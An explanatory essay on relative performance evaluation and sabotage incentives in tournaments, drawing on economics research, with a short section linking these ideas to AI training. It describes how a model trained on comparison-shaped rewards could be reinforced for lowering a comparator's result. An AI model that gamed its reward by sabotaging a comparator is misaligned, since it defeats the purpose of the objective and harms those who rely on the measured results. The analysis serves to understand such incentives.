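# Sabotage incentives under relative performance evaluation and what they imply for AI objectives

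## Relative performance evaluation and the reasons for using it

Relative performance evaluation means scoring or paying an agent by how its result compares with those of others. Suppose a firm employs two salespeople, Ruth and Karim, in neighbouring territories. Each month it pays $1,177 to whoever sold more and $823 to the other. Karim can have an excellent month and still receive the smaller sum if Ruth sells more.

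Relative performance evaluation is common. Teachers grade on a curve, and firms promote the best of several managers. Economists have studied such schemes since the early 1980s, partly because they affect effort and partly because they also let a contestant get ahead by holding a rival back. AI developers now train models on scores with a similar form, a result minus some point of comparison, and it is not obvious which of those scores create the same incentive for sabotage.

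The comparator is whatever the agent's result is compared with. Ruth's comparator is Karim, but it could also be a group average, a computer program, or the best result anyone could have achieved. A tournament is a contest in which prizes depend only on rank, and the prize spread is the difference between the winner's prize and the loser's, here $354. In a tournament, Ruth earns the same whether she beats Karim by one sale or by fifty. The firm could instead pay her $1,000, plus $10 for each unit she sells more than Karim or minus $10 for each unit she sells fewer. That pay is linear in the difference between their outputs, so it depends on the margin. Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, the paper that began the economic theory of tournaments, contrasted rank with "distance".

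In everyday usage, "tournament" can also refer to a linear scheme. *Fees paid to growers for raising broiler chickens varied widely in 2020* (Whitt, 2022) reports that farmers under contract to poultry companies raised 99.5% of American broiler chickens by value in 2020, and that the companies paid them relative to other growers under what the industry often calls a "tournament" system. Most of these contracts are linear schemes, because they adjust a grower's fee by the size of the gap between the grower's costs and the group's average cost. The industry has also used actual tournaments, and *Testing the Theory of Tournaments* (Knoeber and Thurman, 1994) uses data on broiler producers under both kinds of scheme.

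### Cancelling shared luck

The main reason to compare contestants is common noise, which is luck that affects them all alike. Suppose Ruth and Karim would each sell 80 units a month without special effort, and each puts in enough effort to sell 20 more. The regional economy adds 30 units to both totals in a good month and subtracts 30 in a bad one, and head office cannot observe which kind of month it was. Individual luck also adds 6 units to Ruth's total this month and subtracts 4 from Karim's.

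| | Ruth sells | Karim sells | Pay at $10 a unit | Pay by difference | Pay by rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good month | 136 | 126 | $1,360 and $1,260 | $1,100 and $900 | $1,177 and $823 |
| Bad month | 76 | 66 | $760 and $660 | $1,100 and $900 | $1,177 and $823 |

Under a piece rate, a fixed payment per unit, each salesperson's income swings by $600 for a reason neither of them controls. Someone who dislikes risk will want higher average pay to accept such a job, so the firm bears the cost. Both forms of comparison remove the swing.

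Comparing two workers also makes each one's pay depend on the other's private luck. If private luck has a standard deviation of 10 units and regional luck one of 30, Ruth's sales have a variance of 900 + 100, because the variances of independent kinds of luck add. Her piece-rate pay then has a standard deviation of about $316. Regional luck cancels out of the difference between her sales and Karim's, which has a variance of 100 + 100, so pay based on that difference has a standard deviation of about $141. Without regional luck, the standard deviation of her pay would be $100 under the piece rate but still $141 under the comparison. The comparison would then make her income riskier without giving the firm any useful information.

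In *A Comparison of Tournaments and Contracts*, Green and Stokey (1983) described a tournament as judging an agent against a random standard, the opponent's output. They proved that, for agents who dislike risk, the best individual contracts do better than the best tournament when there is no common shock, but the tournament does better when the common shock is variable enough. The tournament also does better once the group is large enough, whatever the size of the shock, because an agent's rank then becomes a very accurate sign of how well that agent did apart from the shock.

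A firm can subtract part of the comparator's result instead of all of it. If it pays Ruth on her own sales minus a fraction *b* of Karim's, she still earns $10 for each extra sale. The risk in her pay is lowest when *b* equals the common variance divided by the sum of the common and private variances, which in the example is 900/1,000, or 0.9. If there is no common luck, this value of *b* is zero.

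### The informativeness argument

Bengt Holmström gave the general form of this reasoning in *Moral hazard and observability* (1979). He studied a principal, such as an employer, who cannot see how hard an agent works and must base pay on an imperfect measure of effort. He showed that any additional information about the agent's action, however imperfect, can make both parties better off. In his 2016 Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, he restated the principle to say that an extra signal has value if and only if it carries information about the agent's action that the existing measure does not.

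If the agent can choose only between high and low effort, the best contract starts from a flat wage and adjusts it according to the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observed result under high effort divided by its probability under low effort. The agent receives a bonus for results that suggest high effort and a penalty for results that suggest low effort. Basing pay on a signal that doesn't change this ratio would only add risk.

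Karim's sales pass the test although Ruth has no control over them. *Should They Compete or Should They Cooperate?* (Fleckinger, Martimort and Roux, 2024), a survey of the theory, uses a model that makes this easy to see. Each agent's result is either high or low, and a correlation term raises the probability of each matching pair of results and lowers that of each mixed pair by the same amount. Suppose, for illustration, that effort raises the chance of a high result from 30% to 60%, the correlation term is 0.1, and Karim is working. Two high results then have a probability of 46% if Ruth works and 28% if she shirks, a ratio of about 1.6. A high result for Ruth and a low one for Karim have a probability of 14% if she works and 2% if she shirks, a ratio of 7. The mixed result is much stronger evidence that Ruth worked, so the firm gets the most from its bonus money by paying her when she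 does well and Karim does not.

With a correlation of zero, both ratios equal 2 and Karim's result is of no use. With a negative correlation, the order reverses, so two high results become the better evidence and the firm should reward the pair for succeeding together. The case for comparison therefore depends on results tending to rise and fall together. Holmström (1982) extended the analysis to many agents in *Moral Hazard in Teams* and wrote, "Competition per se is worthless." In that model, its only value is the information it yields.

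School examinations illustrate the argument. Nalebuff and Stiglitz point out in *Prizes and incentives* that a fixed scale, such as an A for 90 marks, works badly when nobody knows in advance how hard the exam is. In a large class, the average mark reveals the difficulty, and grading by percentile corrects for it without revising the scale. Under some statistical assumptions, including normally distributed luck, the group average contains all the information in the results about the shared conditions, so a principal needs only each agent's result and the average.

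The evidence on whether employers filter out shared luck is mixed. Gibbons and Murphy (1990), in *Relative Performance Evaluation for Chief Executive Officers*, examined 1,668 chief executives at 1,049 American corporations between 1974 and 1986. Pay revisions and the chance of keeping the job rose with the firm's own performance and fell with the performance of its industry and the market, as they expected if boards were comparing the firm with others. However, *CEO Turnover and Relative Performance Evaluation* reports that a drop in the industry-wide part of a firm's performance from the 90th percentile to the 10th doubles the probability that the board forces its chief executive out. Boards seem to correct only partly for shared luck, at least in dismissals.

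Knoeber and Thurman (1995), in *Don't Count Your Chickens*, followed 75 chicken growers over four years and concluded that the growers' contracts shift most of the risk to the companies. Most of that is price risk, which a flat fee per pound would presumably also remove, so the finding is weaker support for comparing growers than it looks.

A principal should also sometimes let pay depend partly on luck. In Holmström's example, a firm that fully removed the effect of oil prices from oil executives' pay would distort their investment decisions. He adds that comparing people who work together either harms cooperation or encourages them to collude.

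### When ranks are easier to observe than amounts

Lazear and Rosen observe that workers' performance is easier to rank than to measure, so a firm may know who did better without knowing how well anyone did. Sales are easy to count, and firms typically pay salespeople by the amount they sell. It is almost impossible to measure what a candidate would add to the company's profits as its president, but the board can still judge which vice-president has performed best and reward that person with the promotion.

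Ranking also removes some measurement errors. If one supervisor assesses both workers and is generous to both, the generosity cancels out, just as a good month does. Fleckinger and colleagues model a measure that sometimes reports two low results as two high ones. With individual bonuses, the firm then wastes money on poor work. A tournament avoids this because the firm pays one prize whatever the results and settles ties with a fair coin. With the numbers used above, however, the tournament is cheaper for the firm than individual bonuses only if the measure misreports more than about 61% of the cases in which both results are low.

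### How much effort a tournament produces

Lazear and Rosen worked out what two identical contestants will do. Each worker's output is effort plus luck:

q = μ + ε

Here μ is the average output that the worker's effort produces, and ε is a random term that averages zero. Effort costs the worker C(μ), and each further unit of μ costs more than the last. The winner receives W₁ and the loser W₂. Both workers are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about their average income minus the cost of effort.

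Ruth wins if her effort and luck together exceed Karim's, that is, if his luck minus hers is smaller than her effort minus his. Write G for the cumulative distribution of that difference in luck and g for its density. Her probability of winning is then G(μ_R − μ_K), and her expected payoff is

W₂ + (W₁ − W₂) G(μ_R − μ_K) − C(μ_R)

She takes Karim's effort as given and raises her own until one more unit costs as much as it brings in:

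C′(μ_R) = (W₁ − W₂) g(μ_R − μ_K)

Karim faces the same problem, so in a symmetric equilibrium the two efforts are equal and the gap between them is zero:

C′(μ) = (W₁ − W₂) g(0)

The left side is the marginal cost of effort. On the right, g(0) measures how likely a near tie is, since a little extra effort changes who wins only in a near tie. For normally distributed private luck with standard deviation σ, g(0) = 1/(2σ√π). If σ is 10 units, g(0) is 0.028, so one extra sale raises Ruth's chance of winning by about 2.8 percentage points. With a spread of $354, that is worth $10. If σ doubled, the firm would need twice the spread for the same effort. Common noise does not appear in the condition because it adds equally to both outputs. The level of the prizes does not appear either, so adding $100 to both makes the job more attractive but does not change effort.

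A tournament can therefore match a piece rate when workers are risk-neutral. A worker paid *r* per unit exerts effort until C′(μ) = r, and effort is efficient when *r* equals the value of a unit to the firm. A tournament produces the same effort if the firm sets the spread so that (W₁ − W₂) g(0) equals that value. If a unit is worth $10 and selling *e* units beyond the first 80 costs a worker $0.25*e*², either scheme leads Ruth and Karim to sell 20 extra units each. Each worker's expected sales of 100 units are then worth $1,000. If competition for workers holds the firm to zero profit, the prizes must average $1,000, which together with the spread gives the $1,177 and $823 of the opening example.

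The two schemes are not equivalent if workers dislike risk, because they expose workers to different gambles. Either scheme can then be better, depending on the workers' tastes and how much of the luck they share. A contest also needs a fair amount of chance to work. If σ is reduced to 2 in the example, the matching spread falls to $71. An even chance of winning that is worth about $35, but the effort costs $100, so either worker would do better to stop trying and accept the loser's prize.

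Lazear and Rosen let each contestant choose only effort. But Ruth's probability of winning depends on the gap between the two outputs, which she could widen just as well by sabotage. Sabotage means using time or resources to lower a rival's actual or measured result in order to gain in the comparison.

### Vocabulary from machine learning

The AI models discussed here are large mathematical functions whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, often many billions of them. A model's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions or answers, usually by assigning a probability to each option in a given situation. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task during training, such as everything a coding model does between receiving a bug report and submitting a fix.

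The reward is a number that the training set-up assigns to a rollout or to a step within it, such as 1 if the fix passes its tests and 0 if it fails. A loss is a number that training is meant to reduce, and developers who train on rewards design the loss so that lowering it makes high-reward behaviour more likely. A gradient update is one small change to the parameters, in the direction calculated to reduce the loss fastest. Training repeats rollouts, rewards and updates many times.

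Reward plays roughly the role that pay plays in the economics. But Ruth works harder because she foresees the prize, whereas an update makes whatever the model did in high-scoring rollouts more probable, even if the model foresaw nothing. If some of those rollouts scored well because the model lowered the comparator's result, the update reinforces that too. Developers also often subtract a baseline to reduce the randomness of the update. The score then has the form of a comparison, even when nothing the model does in the rollout can change the baseline.

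## Sabotage: the incentive and what sets its size

When Ruth and Karim compete in a tournament, a sale he loses helps her as much as a sale she makes. According to Chowdhury and Gürtler's survey *Sabotage in Contests* (2015), the first economists to allow for sabotage in contests were Ronald Dye, in *The Trouble with Tournaments* (1984), and Edward Lazear, in *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics* (1989). Lazear defines sabotage as any costly action by which one worker reduces another's output.

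This definition leaves out a worker who unfairly marks down a rival's work in a peer review, because the review doesn't change the rival's actual output. It also includes a colleague who accidentally deletes half of a shared database while tidying it and has nothing to gain. The earlier definition of sabotage includes the unfair review but not the accident. A worker may be deterred from sabotage by the effort of doing the damage, the effort of hiding it, or the expected penalty.

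Sabotage doesn't require a plan. Female satin bowerbirds judge males by their bowers, the decorated structures males build, and males often destroy each other's bowers. Presumably they do this because the habit has helped males mate over many generations, not because any bird understands the contest.

### Neighbouring kinds of behaviour

Sabotage takes effort, whereas a worker who declines to help a colleague usually saves effort. The incentive is the same, however, since a sale that Ruth helps Karim close counts against her as much as a sale she spoils counts for her. Microsoft ranked employees against one another under its chief executive Steve Ballmer, and an engineer reported that people would "openly sabotage other people's efforts". Some did it subtly, by withholding information so that colleagues did not get ahead in the rankings. This behavior is hard to classify because merely staying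 silent takes no effort. But *Sabotage in Contests* (Amegashie, 2013) describes contestants who go out of their way to hide information that they ought to share, and that belongs with sabotage.

Cheating to raise one's own score, for example by taking drugs in sport, also widens the gap but leaves the rival's work intact. The boxer Sonny Liston allegedly put a banned substance on his gloves that irritated the eyes of his opponent, Cassius Clay, later Muhammad Ali. If so, he both cheated, because he broke the rules, and committed sabotage, because he hindered Clay. Some sabotage breaks no rule, as when the soup maker Progresso pointed out in advertisements that its rival Campbell's sold 95 soups containing monosodium glutamate.

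People typically punish others for breaking a norm or acting unfairly, often with no material gain to themselves. But a powerful contestant can set the norm and so present sabotage as punishment. Burma's military rulers presented the house arrest of Aung San Suu Kyi, whose party won 59% of the vote in 1990, as a punishment. Chowdhury and Gürtler classify it as sabotage because it kept a rival out of power.

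Nastiness is harm done for its own sake, so it would continue even if winner and loser received equal prizes, whereas sabotage would stop. Envy is harder to classify, because a worker who hates to trail a colleague has some reason to harm that colleague even when their pay is equal, and a prize adds another. Chowdhury and Gürtler treat envy as lowering the cost of sabotage, so an envious worker does more of it for the same prize.

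### Adding sabotage to the two-player model

Let *e* be the number of sales that a worker's effort adds and *s* the number that the same worker's sabotage takes away from the rival. Leaving out the sales that each would make anyway, Ruth's output is e_R − s_K plus luck, and Karim's is e_K − s_R plus luck. With G again the distribution of the difference in their luck, and g its density, her expected payoff is

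W₂ + (W₁ − W₂) G(e_R + s_R − e_K − s_K) − C(e_R, s_R)

Her effort and her sabotage enter G in the same way. She raises each until one more unit costs as much as it brings in:

(W₁ − W₂) g(e_R + s_R − e_K − s_K) = marginal cost of effort = marginal cost of sabotage

A contestant adds sabotage until the marginal gain in the probability of winning, multiplied by the prize spread, equals the marginal cost. A larger spread therefore produces more sabotage, as does anything that lowers the marginal cost. Closer contests also produce more sabotage, because a small drop in a rival's output is more likely to change who wins.

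If Ruth and Karim are alike, they choose the same amount of sabotage, so it cancels out of the comparison and each still wins half the time. Both have spent effort on sabotage, and the firm has lost the sales.

Pay that is linear in the difference between their sales creates the same incentive. If the firm pays Ruth $10 for each unit of the gap, she earns $10 more for every sale Karim loses. If it subtracts only nine-tenths of his sales, the best correction for shared luck in the earlier example, she earns $9 more. The weight that corrects for luck also determines her reward for harming him, although this does no damage if she cannot affect his sales.

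### A worked example and the case for compressing pay

Suppose a unit of output is worth 1 to the firm, effort costs a worker e²/2, and sabotage costs ks²/2. The number *k* shows how expensive sabotage is compared with work, so if *k* is 3, any amount of sabotage costs three times as much as the same amount of effort. Write *b* for the strength of the incentive, which is the prize spread times g(0). The marginal costs are *e* and *ks*, so each worker chooses

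e = b and s = b/k

Expected output per worker is e − s, or b(1 − 1/k). The surplus is that output minus the costs of effort and sabotage:

b(1 − 1/k) − (b²/2)(1 + 1/k)

The prizes do not appear in the surplus because they only move money between the firm and the workers. If *k* is above 1, the surplus is largest when *b* = (*k* − 1)/(*k* + 1).

| Cost of sabotage, *k* | Best *b* (also effort) | Sabotage at best *b* | Surplus at best *b* | Surplus if *b* stays at 1 |
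|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage impossible | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 0.80 | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.08 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.00 |

Without sabotage, the best *b* is 1, the full value of a unit. With *k* at 3, the firm should halve *b*. If it keeps *b* at 1, each worker produces 1 unit, loses a third of it to the rival's sabotage and bears costs equal to the other two-thirds, leaving no surplus. With *k* at or below 1, workers destroy at least as much as they produce, and no tournament is worth running. In the earlier example, where each sale was worth $10, the firm would cut the prize spread from $354 to $177 if *k* were 3. Ruth and Karim would then each make 10 extra sales instead of 20, and each would spoil about 3 of the other's sales instead of about 7.

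This is Lazear's case for pay compression, meaning a smaller gap between high and low pay. He argues that when pay depends on comparisons, compression reduces uncooperative behaviour, so some compression is efficient within the group whose members the firm compares. Personnel managers often defend compression as good for harmony, but Lazear points out that it could just as well lower morale, since the better workers may resent it.

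The gain in the worked example comes entirely from lower costs. Halving *b* from 1 to 1/2 halves output per worker, from two-thirds to one-third, but cuts the workers' costs by three-quarters. Sabotage remains a third of effort in both cases, because that ratio depends only on *k*. Compression would raise output only if sabotage responded to the prize more strongly than effort does.

Other models differ on how effort and sabotage respond to the prize. In a two-stage model of Amegashie's, effort rises with the prize only up to a threshold, and beyond it a bigger prize produces only more sabotage. A firm above the threshold could cut the prize to that level without losing effort. In a special case in *Sabotage in Promotion Tournaments* (Chen 2003), sabotage does not depend on the prize at all, so compressing the prize would only reduce effort. Chowdhury and Gürtler consider the assumptions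 behind that case very restrictive. The general argument for some compression is convincing, but the right amount depends on how strongly effort and sabotage each respond to the prize, which a firm would have to measure.

Workers also differ in how hard they find sabotage. Tachibanaki and Takeuchi (2004), in *Treatment of Hawks and Doves*, rework Lazear's model with quadratic costs and call workers "hawks" if they find sabotage easier than work, which corresponds to a *k* below 1. When two hawks compete, each one's expected output is negative. The paper also matches a hawk with a "dove", who finds work easier than sabotage. The dove produces more, but the hawk destroys all of it, and the dove's smaller amount of sabotage destroys all that the hawk produces. The two then win equally often, so the firm cannot tell from the outcome which of them is more productive.

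### Which rival to attack

With three or more contestants, a saboteur has to choose a target. Chen found that abler members of an organisation attract more attacks, and that the ablest may not have the best chance of promotion. *Selection Tournaments, Sabotage, and Participation* (Münster, 2006) explains how contestants who know one another's abilities choose a target. Taking a sale from a rival changes who wins only if it moves the saboteur past that rival and the saboteur also beats everyone else. A saboteur who has just overtaken the strongest rival has probably beaten the weaker ones as well, but one who has just overtaken a weak rival probably still trails the strongest and so gains nothing from the damage.

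In a variant of Münster's example, Ruth and Karim now compete for a single prize with Lena, who finds both effort and sabotage twice as costly as they do. A unit of sabotage costs as much as a unit of effort, each worker's cost of sabotage depends only on how much they do in total, and luck is large enough for the equilibrium to exist. For a suitable prize, the numbers are as follows.

| | Sales from effort | Sabotage committed | Sabotage suffered | Expected net sales |
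|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 12 | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| Karim | 12 | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| Lena | 6 | 3 | 1 | 5 |

All three have the same chance of winning, although Ruth and Karim each sell twice as much through effort as Lena. If Ruth's chance were better than Lena's, Karim could improve his own odds with no extra work by moving some of his sabotage from Lena to Ruth. Such shifts stop helping only when the chances are equal. In this example, Lena's costs could be up to two and a half times those of her rivals before the chances became unequal. A firm that ran the tournament to find its best salesperson would be choosing at random.

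Complete equality depends on the assumption that each unit of sabotage does the same damage however much the victim has already suffered. In Chen's model the damage varies, and the contestant with the highest expected output is not always the main target. If one contestant is far better than the rest, the others sabotage only her, but she still has the best chance of winning.

Several other conditions move the attack away from the ablest:

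- Some contestants are easier to harm. New employees depend on colleagues for information about the job, and in Münster's model such easy victims end up with a lower chance of winning.
- The prizes may penalise the last place instead of rewarding the first. Huang, Hsueh and Zhao (2024), in *Selection Efficiency in Multiple-Prize Tournaments with Sabotage*, show that contestants then have reason to attack the weaker rival, because pushing someone else into last place is the surest way to avoid it. This can improve the firm's chance of picking the best.
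- In a contest between teams, the least able member can be the best target. Amegashie explains that this happens when each member's contribution has diminishing returns and makes the others' contributions more valuable. A unit lost from the smallest contribution then hurts the team most.
- In a knockout contest, the strongest semi-finalist may help the weaker player in the other semi-final in order to face an easier final.

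### Discouraged effort and reluctant entrants

In the two-player example, players who expect sabotage do not work less. Each player's effort equals *b* whatever the rival does, because Karim's sabotage removes a fixed number of Ruth's sales and leaves the value of her next sale unchanged. Sabotage would discourage effort only if working harder made a player suffer more from it.

One such link is a visible lead. *Sabotage in dynamic tournaments* (Gürtler and Münster, 2010) studies three players who compete over two rounds. In the last round, the others concentrate their sabotage on a leader who is still within reach. If all three start level, none of them works in the first round, since a lead would only make them a target, and none sabotages anyone either. When the players differ in ability, they may instead sabotage the underdog in the first round. Later work by the same two economists adds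 the psychological harm of being sabotaged, and players may then help their rivals or even sabotage themselves early on to avoid standing out.

Ishida (2012), in *Dynamically Sabotage-Proof Tournaments*, compares the problem to the ratchet effect, in which workers hold back because good results this year bring harder targets next year. In that model, the possibility of sabotage alone can prevent a firm from obtaining the most efficient level of effort. Münster sees a similar problem with training, because employees who expect their ability to attract sabotage have less reason to improve.

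Sabotage can also keep able people out of a contest. In the example with Lena, Ruth's effort and sabotage cost her the equivalent of 90 units of output, and Lena's cost her 45. They are equally likely to win, so Lena gains more from taking part. If both could earn the same elsewhere, Ruth would be the first to leave. Münster shows that in some cases only the least able enter, so the tournament is certain to select one of them. The firm could pay everyone a fixed sum to enter, but a sum high enough to attract the ablest would overpay the others. If the cost of effort rises steeply enough, however, abler contestants gain more from the contest than the others do, despite the sabotage against them.

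### The number of rivals

When Ruth takes a sale from Karim in a field of eleven, the other nine contestants benefit as much as she does, without any effort of their own. Her sabotage is a public good for them. Konrad (2000), in *Sabotage in Rent-Seeking Contests*, concluded that this makes sabotage a "small number" phenomenon, meaning that it is more likely when there are few contestants.

Suppose the contestants are identical. If Ruth makes one more sale, she gains one sale on every rival. To gain as much by sabotage, she would have to take a sale from each of them. Taking one sale from one of *n* − 1 rivals therefore raises her chance of winning by only 1/(*n* − 1) as much as making a sale herself. If the cost of sabotage depends on its total, as in the example with Lena, the ratio of sabotage to effort falls from 1/*k* to 1/(*k*(*n* − 1)). With *k* at 3 and eleven contestants, sabotage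 is a thirtieth of effort, and the best *b* is 0.96 instead of 0.5, so the firm hardly needs to compress pay.

The argument fails if one act harms every rival. Amegashie repeats a story from the magazine editor John Dvorak about a friend who was promoted after breaking into the office messaging system, sabotaging the workgroup software and manipulating colleagues' calendars. Damage to shared software can hold back everyone who relies on it. The saboteur then gains as much from a unit of sabotage as from a unit of effort, however large the field, and each worker is harmed by the sabotage of all the others. With *k* at 3, four contestants would destroy everything they produced, and a larger field would make matters worse. Experiments in which sabotage hits all rivals have also found no fall in sabotage as the field grows.

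Very cheap sabotage can also outweigh the effect of the number of contestants. *Competition and Collaboration in Crowdsourcing Communities* (2024) models online contests in which participants rate one another's entries. In an example with a $5,000 prize, strong contestants sabotage other strong ones if doing so costs them between 6 and 23 cents. Weak contestants sabotage nobody in that range because they have little to gain, since the strong entries would still rank above theirs.

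### When sabotage does some good

In the contests discussed so far, effort is useful to the organiser. In a rent-seeking contest, people spend resources to win a larger share of something that already exists, such as a government licence. Their effort adds nothing to it, so discouraging that effort is a benefit. Chowdhury and Gürtler give the example of employees who seek promotion by lobbying or bribing their superior. If such behaviour provokes sabotage from the other candidates, fewer employees will try it.

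Exposing a political opponent's lie also fits the definition of sabotage, since it takes effort and reduces the opponent's votes. But this damage corrects a measurement that the lie had distorted, so voters can judge the candidates better. Exposure also makes lying less attractive.

It is less certain whether sabotage reduces waste overall. Konrad found that the possibility of sabotage can increase lobbying effort, so that contestants use up a larger share of the prize in competing for it.

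## Noise: gaining from variance and from unclear measurement

Ruth can also gain by changing how much luck decides the contest. She could neglect her small customers and spend the month pursuing one huge contract that she will probably not win. Her sales would become more variable, while Karim's sales and the firm's record of them would stay the same. Or she could muddle the sales records so that head office often gets wrong which of them sold more. Their actual sales would not change, but the comparison would become less informative. Either act could be called "adding noise", but only muddling the records necessarily interferes with someone else's result.

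### Taking risks to come first

*Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*, by Caspar Oesterheld for the Cooperative AI Foundation, gives an example of how prizes for rank encourage risk-taking in contests between computer programs. One strategy reliably scores 90 and places between tenth and twentieth. Another has a one-in-ten chance of scoring 100 and coming first, and otherwise scores 0. The second strategy averages only 10, but it is the better choice if only first place wins a prize.

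A given score is less likely to win when there are more rivals. If each rival's score is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100, independently of the others, a score of 90 beats all *n* rivals with probability 0.9ⁿ.

| Number of rivals | Chance that a sure 90 comes first | Chance that the gamble comes first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% |
| 10 | 35% | 10% |
| 22 | 9.8% | 10% |
| 99 | 0.003% | 10% |

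The number of prizes matters too. If 50 of 100 contestants won equal prizes, a score of 90 would almost always win one, while the gamble would still win one only 10% of the time. The gamble is attractive because prizes depend on rank, not simply because contestants are compared. If each contestant were paid its score minus the average of the others, the sure 90 would earn 40 on average and the gamble −40.

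With two contestants, variance helps whoever is behind on average. Let *d* be the number of sales by which Ruth's expected total exceeds Karim's, and *s* the standard deviation of the difference in their luck. If luck is normally distributed, Ruth wins with probability Φ(d/s), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If she is 10 sales ahead on average and each worker's private luck has a standard deviation of 10, *s* is about 14 and she wins 76% of the time. If Karim switches to a sales method with the same average but a standard deviation of 30, his chance of winning rises from 24% to 38%. He would still gain slightly if the new method reduced his average by 12 sales. Ruth gains from less variance. If Karim keeps his old method and she halves the standard deviation of her own luck, her chance rises from 76% to 81%.

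Increasing variance alone can't improve the odds of evenly matched contestants, but it can save them effort. In *Tournament Rewards and Risk Taking*, Hvide (2002) lets the contestants in Lazear and Rosen's model choose both how hard they work and how variable their output is. In the only equilibrium, they take too much risk and put in little effort.

A version of the running example gives a similar result. Ruth and Karim openly choose their sales methods before deciding how hard to work. With steady methods, each makes 20 extra sales, at an effort cost of $100. If Ruth switches to the method with a standard deviation of 30, a near tie becomes less likely, so an extra sale is worth less to both. Each then makes only about 9 extra sales, at a cost of about $20, and still wins half the time. Karim gains a little more by switching as well, and each then makes about 7. The workers are better off,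 but the firm loses about two-thirds of the extra sales.

Hvide thinks this may help explain why firms use relative pay for executives less than theory predicts. Giving the top prize to the most moderate output instead of the highest could sustain low risk and high effort. Hvide suggests this might account for workplace norms that seem to promote mediocrity.

### Weightlifters and other contestants

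Researchers can rarely tell a risky choice from an unlucky result. Weightlifting is an exception, because athletes announce each weight before they attempt it, and a heavier weight brings a higher score but a greater chance of failure. *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments* (Genakos and Pagliero, 2012) studies 3,763 athletes at Olympic Games and at World and European Championships between 1990 and 2006. Better athletes both rank higher and lift more, so comparing different athletes would be misleading. The strictest analysis therefore compares each athlete only with themselves, as their rank changes during a competition.

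Announced weights rose from first place to sixth and then declined. Below seventeenth place they did not differ significantly from a leader's, presumably because those athletes had little hope of catching up. The estimated gap between first and sixth place was about 0.7 to 0.9 kg in the simpler models. It was at least 1.8 kg, half the average increase from one attempt to the next, in models that allow for the effect of earlier attempts on rank. The largest differences between neighbouring places were between first and second and between third and fourth, where the medals end, which is good evidence that the athletes were responding to the prizes.

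However, leaders were also less likely to lift a given weight. The same athlete was at least 10% more likely to lift it when in sixth place than when in first. Leaders might therefore choose lighter weights partly because they expect to lift badly under pressure.

Other studies have more mixed results. Nishihata and Otani (2024), in *Reference Points, Risk-Taking Behavior, and Competitive Outcomes in Sequential Settings*, found that amateur bench-pressers attempted heavier weights under pressure from rivals below as well as above them, so defending a lead does not always make people cautious. Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel (2018), in *Rankings and Risk‐Taking in the Finance Industry*, ran experiments with 657 finance professionals. Underperforming professionals took more risk when competing for either rank or tournament pay, whereas only tournament pay affected a comparison group of students.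 *Leading-Effect, Risk-Taking and Sabotage in Two-Stage Tournaments* examines a natural experiment with professional teams and finds neither the extra risk-taking by trailing teams nor the sabotage by leading teams that theory predicts.

### Forecasting contests

A forecaster can take risks by misreporting a probability. Organisers commonly score a forecast as 1 − (r − x)², where *r* is the reported probability and *x* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. This scoring rule is "proper", meaning that forecasters maximise their expected score by reporting what they believe. Honest reporting would therefore maximise their expected pay if pay equalled score, but most contests instead give a prize to whoever has the highest total score.

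*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) describes two forecasters, one who believes an event has a probability of 0.8 and one who believes it is 0.9. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event does not happen, which she considers 20% likely. If she reports 0.95 instead, she wins whenever the event happens, which she considers 80% likely, and her expected score falls only from 0.84 to about 0.82. *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (Lichtendahl and Winkler, 2007) showed more generally that a forecaster who wants to beat another should typically exaggerate towards 0 or 1.

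Some contestants plan this way. Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 contest on the data-science platform Kaggle to predict college basketball games. Landgraf modelled the other competitors' likely entries as well as the games, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five, which won prizes.

*Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) proves that honesty is not always the best strategy, even in a contest with many events, because a forecaster who is far ahead can gain by hedging. It was commonly believed that enough events would make honesty the best strategy. Suppose there are 13 events, each with one outcome that is 90% likely. One forecaster knows which outcome that is, while her rivals know nothing, report 50% every time and score 0.75 per event.

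| Her report for the likely outcome | Score if it happens | Score if it does not | Likely outcomes needed to win | Average score per event | Chance of losing the contest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% (honest) | 0.99 | 0.19 | 10 of 13 | 0.91 | 3.4% |
| 70% (hedged) | 0.91 | 0.51 | 8 of 13 | 0.87 | 0.1% |

She gives up some of her average score to protect her lead, as Ruth does when she chooses steadier sales. Monroe and colleagues show that in contests of this kind no equilibrium is even approximately honest, however many events there are. But the incentive to hedge can be very weak. With 32 events, the honest forecaster in this example would lose only about once in 1,200 contests, so hedging could hardly improve her chances.

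Two forecasters will be roughly honest if they are closely matched and uncertain enough about each other's scores. Each one's chance of winning then rises almost linearly with her score, so maximising that chance is nearly the same as maximising her expected score. With three or more strong forecasters, each has to beat the best of the others, and Monroe and colleagues expect that exaggeration will again improve a forecaster's chance of winning.

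Paying forecasters by how far they outscore the others removes the problem. *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules* (Kilgour and Gerchak, 2004) proposes paying each forecaster her own score minus the average score of the others. Her report cannot change that average, so reporting honestly still maximises her expected pay. But she would gain by misleading the others before they report.

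Witkowski and colleagues proved that when forecasters compete for a single prize, no rule for picking the winner can always make honesty strictly the best choice unless it includes some randomness. They propose a lottery in which a better relative score brings a higher chance of the prize. For a contest with many independent events, they would run one lottery per event and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of events grows, the chance that the most accurate forecaster wins the prize approaches 100%.

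### Blurring the comparison

Errors in the records weaken the incentive to work because they add to the luck that decides the contest and usually lower g(0), the likelihood of a near tie in Lazear and Rosen's model. If the errors double the standard deviation of each worker's luck from 10 to 20, an extra sale is worth $5 to the worker instead of $10.

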